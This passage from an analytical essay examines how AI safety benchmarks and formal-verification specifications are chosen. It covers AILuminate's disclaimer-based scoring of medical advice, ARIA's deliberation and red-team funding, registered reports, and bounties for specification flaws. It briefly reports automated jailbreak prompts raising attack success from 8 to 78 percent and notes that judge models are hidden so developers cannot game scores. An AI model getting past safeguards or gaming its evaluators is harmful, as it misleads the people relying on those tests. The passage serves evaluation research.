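- Harm that develops over a long conversation.
- Inaccurate medical advice.

Medical advice shows how a committee can drift toward measuring what is easy to check. Under the rules for specialised advice, assessors check whether a response includes a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose can pass if it adds "consult a doctor", while one that gives the right dose fails if it omits the warning. Checking for a disclaimer is quick and gives consistent results across thousands of answers, whereas checking the medical content would require doctors.

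Outsiders who write a test can evidently prefer measurable properties, as insiders do. When MLCommons began work on bias, the group narrowed the topic to stereotypes about men and women to make the problem more tractable. It measured these stereotypes by comparing the emotional tone of answers to pairs of prompts that differed only in gender.

The committee has since returned to some of what it omitted. In a pilot study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. MLCommons then drafted a separate benchmark for attacks that try to get around a model's safeguards, and all 39 models it tested did worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test. MLCommons lists the draft's limits: it tests one exchange at a time, in English, and the results are anonymous, so buyers can't use them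 to compare products.

Industry capture is a reasonable worry. A group that works by consensus gives any large participant some power to delay the inclusion of a hazard on which its product does badly, though Ghosh and colleagues report no such case. Secrecy adds to the problem because outsiders can't check the AI models that judge the answers. MLCommons hides the details of these models as a sensible protection against Goodhart's law, since a developer could use them to get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

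### Asking people how much risk they accept

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they held no public comment period. The closest equivalent was a pilot by Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. These contributors knew more about local forms of abuse than the benchmark's main suppliers, who had relied partly on machine translation, but they were professionals rather than a cross-section of those affected.

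ARIA is paying for research on better ways to set safety specifications. Ammann wants people to deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications, and is also interested in mathematical ways to combine their preferences. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on this work lists six teams. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads one on combining preferences about safety, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads another on specifications written through deliberation.

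An invented example shows why the method of combining answers matters. A town of 10,000 households has to decide how often an AI system that runs the local grid may cause a day-long blackout. To keep bills low, 9,900 households would accept one every five years. The other 100 include someone who depends on a ventilator, and would accept one every hundred years. A majority vote gives five years. Averaging the yearly rates barely changes that:

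(9,900 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 0.198 blackouts a year

If the most exposed households had a veto, the limit would be a hundred years and everybody would pay for it. If people talked to each other, they might find a cheaper solution, such as a backup battery for each of the hundred homes. No formula for combining the original numbers would produce that solution, because it changes the specification as well as the threshold.

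Deliberation takes time, and whoever runs it chooses the participants and the questions. It also seems far from affecting real specifications. ARIA's call relies on a network of security specialists, infrastructure operators and other likely users to help get the cybersecurity specifications right. They know how the systems work, but the call doesn't mention the households that would lose power in an attack.

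### Fixing the specification in advance

Psychologists have tried a simpler reform, registered reports, which journals accept before the results are in. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

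Suppose both groups tested equally plausible hypotheses and unpublished failures were the only cause of the difference. Then 44 of every 100 ordinary studies would succeed and 56 would fail. For 96 percent of the published papers to be positive, journals would have to publish all 44 successes and only about 2 of the failures.

The explanation is probably less extreme. Scheel and colleagues also suggest that ordinary papers contain more false positives, and researchers may choose the registered format for hypotheses they already doubt. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to match each registered report with a similar ordinary paper, and noted still relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended.

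Machine learning seems to have a similar problem. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid dynamics. 93 percent of the articles claimed to beat standard methods, but 79 percent of those claims relied on weak comparisons. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) argues for registered reports in machine learning and adds that they give researchers early feedback.

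A registered specification would work in much the same way. Before trying a proof, a researcher would submit the hazard, the property, the threshold, the simplified system and a time limit. Reviewers would ask whether a successful proof would reduce the hazard, and the journal would publish the outcome whether or not the proof succeeded. Researchers could still decide afterwards that a failure was acceptable, as happened with property 2 of the collision adviser, but readers would see that the standard had changed.

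Preregistration would be harder to enforce in verification than in psychology. A psychologist usually has to recruit people before learning the answer, but a verification researcher can often run a tool for a few minutes, see that the property holds, and then register it. Reviewers could prevent this by asking for the specification before anyone has built the system, or by choosing some of the test cases themselves.

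Specifications also improve during the work. A failed proof often reveals a bad assumption, and Fisher and colleagues advise developing a system and its proof together. A strict rule against changes would lock in early mistakes, so researchers should be able to amend a registered specification if they record the date and the reason.

Registration alone does not stop a researcher from choosing an easy property. Reviewers who care about the hazard must do that, and reviewers from the same field may share its habits. The extra round of review also delays the work, which matters little for a proof that takes a year but could severely disrupt a team on an eight-week cycle.

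### Paying for flaws and for harder properties

Software companies often pay outsiders to find bugs, and they could also pay them to find flaws in a specification. To claim the reward, someone would have to show either a system that satisfies every property in the specification and still causes the hazard it was meant to prevent, or correct behaviour that the specification forbids. Fonseca and colleagues' altered IronFleet server, which could process a payment twice, would have been a strong submission.

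IronFleet's developers denied that this was a bug, so a reward scheme needs a rule for settling such disputes. The simplest rule is to publish a list of hazards beforehand. A list that included "a customer pays twice" would have largely settled this one.

The nearest working example is ARIA's red team, which has to test the whole argument for a system's security, including the threat model. ARIA pays the team for reports in each cycle, so it earns its fee even if it finds nothing. For a specification that experts have already examined, paying this way is probably better than offering a bounty. Suppose a month of a specialist's time costs £10,000 and has a 1 in 20 chance of revealing a serious flaw. A bounty would have to exceed £200,000 for the specialist to expect a profit, and would have to be higher still to attract anyone who dislikes risk. Bounties make more sense for new specifications,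 where flaws are common and many people can look for them.

Neither method ensures that the flaws it finds get fixed. Amorim and colleagues note that researchers already have tools for finding harmful drone commands, but the software's maintainers consider few of the findings a problem and so fix few. Whoever pays for the search should also require a public answer to each finding. A cheaper alternative is a shared list of known weaknesses. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes one that grew out of an early version of AILuminate, whose developers had collected ways the benchmark could give people a false sense of safety.

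Funders can also raise the rewards for hard properties. In the numerical example earlier, a success on the hard property had to earn more than four times the credit of a success on the easy one before researchers would switch. ARIA doesn't pay by difficulty, since each team's budget is about £2.5 to £3.5 million. It tries to get the same effect by rejecting projects of marginal value and expecting harder targets as AI improves. DARPA similarly gave the attackers a stronger starting position after each success by the builders.

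Partial credit would help researchers whose attempt at a hard property falls short. A funder might reward a proof that holds under narrower assumptions, or a clear account of why no proof worked. Researchers might collect partial credit indefinitely and never finish, so the credit should probably shrink each time.

Extra credit also depends on someone's estimate of the harm each property would prevent, and researchers have an interest in seeing their own topic rated as serious. Funders may also favour work they can assess. ARIA judges projects partly on how precise the specification is and rejects vague claims. That is right for a programme about proofs, but work on a hazard that nobody can yet state precisely would not be funded, and another funder would have to pay for someone to specify it.

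### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who acts | What changes for the researcher | Evidence so far | Main costs and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed funding | A funder such as ARIA | Must propose targets the funder will accept | Eight cybersecurity projects under way, no results yet | Sudden changes of plan; short cycles favour quick results |
| Outside attackers | A paid, independent red team | Has to withstand attacks on the whole system, including properties left unproved | HACMS vehicles resisted attacks lasting six weeks | Expensive proofs; the funder decides which attacks are allowed |
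| Shared test | A committee such as the AILuminate working group | Loses the choice of hazards and scoring rules | Wide participation and a published list of omissions | Influence of companies; hazards that are hard to test drop out |
| Public deliberation | People exposed to the risk | Receives a threshold, and sometimes a different specification | Mostly research and small pilots | Slow; the organiser chooses participants and questions |
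| Registered specification | Journals and reviewers | Commits to a property before the result and can publish a failure | Far fewer positive results in psychology; untested for safety proofs | Extra delay; people can run the proof secretly first |
| Rewards for specification flaws | Anyone, or a paid reviewer | Must answer people who find what the specification missed | ARIA's red team is the nearest example | Disputes over what counts; trivial claims; flaws left unrepaired |
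| Extra or partial credit | Funders, journals and competitions | Risks less by attempting a hard property | Mostly theory, plus the rising difficulty in HACMS | Depends on guesses about harm; people may settle for partial results |
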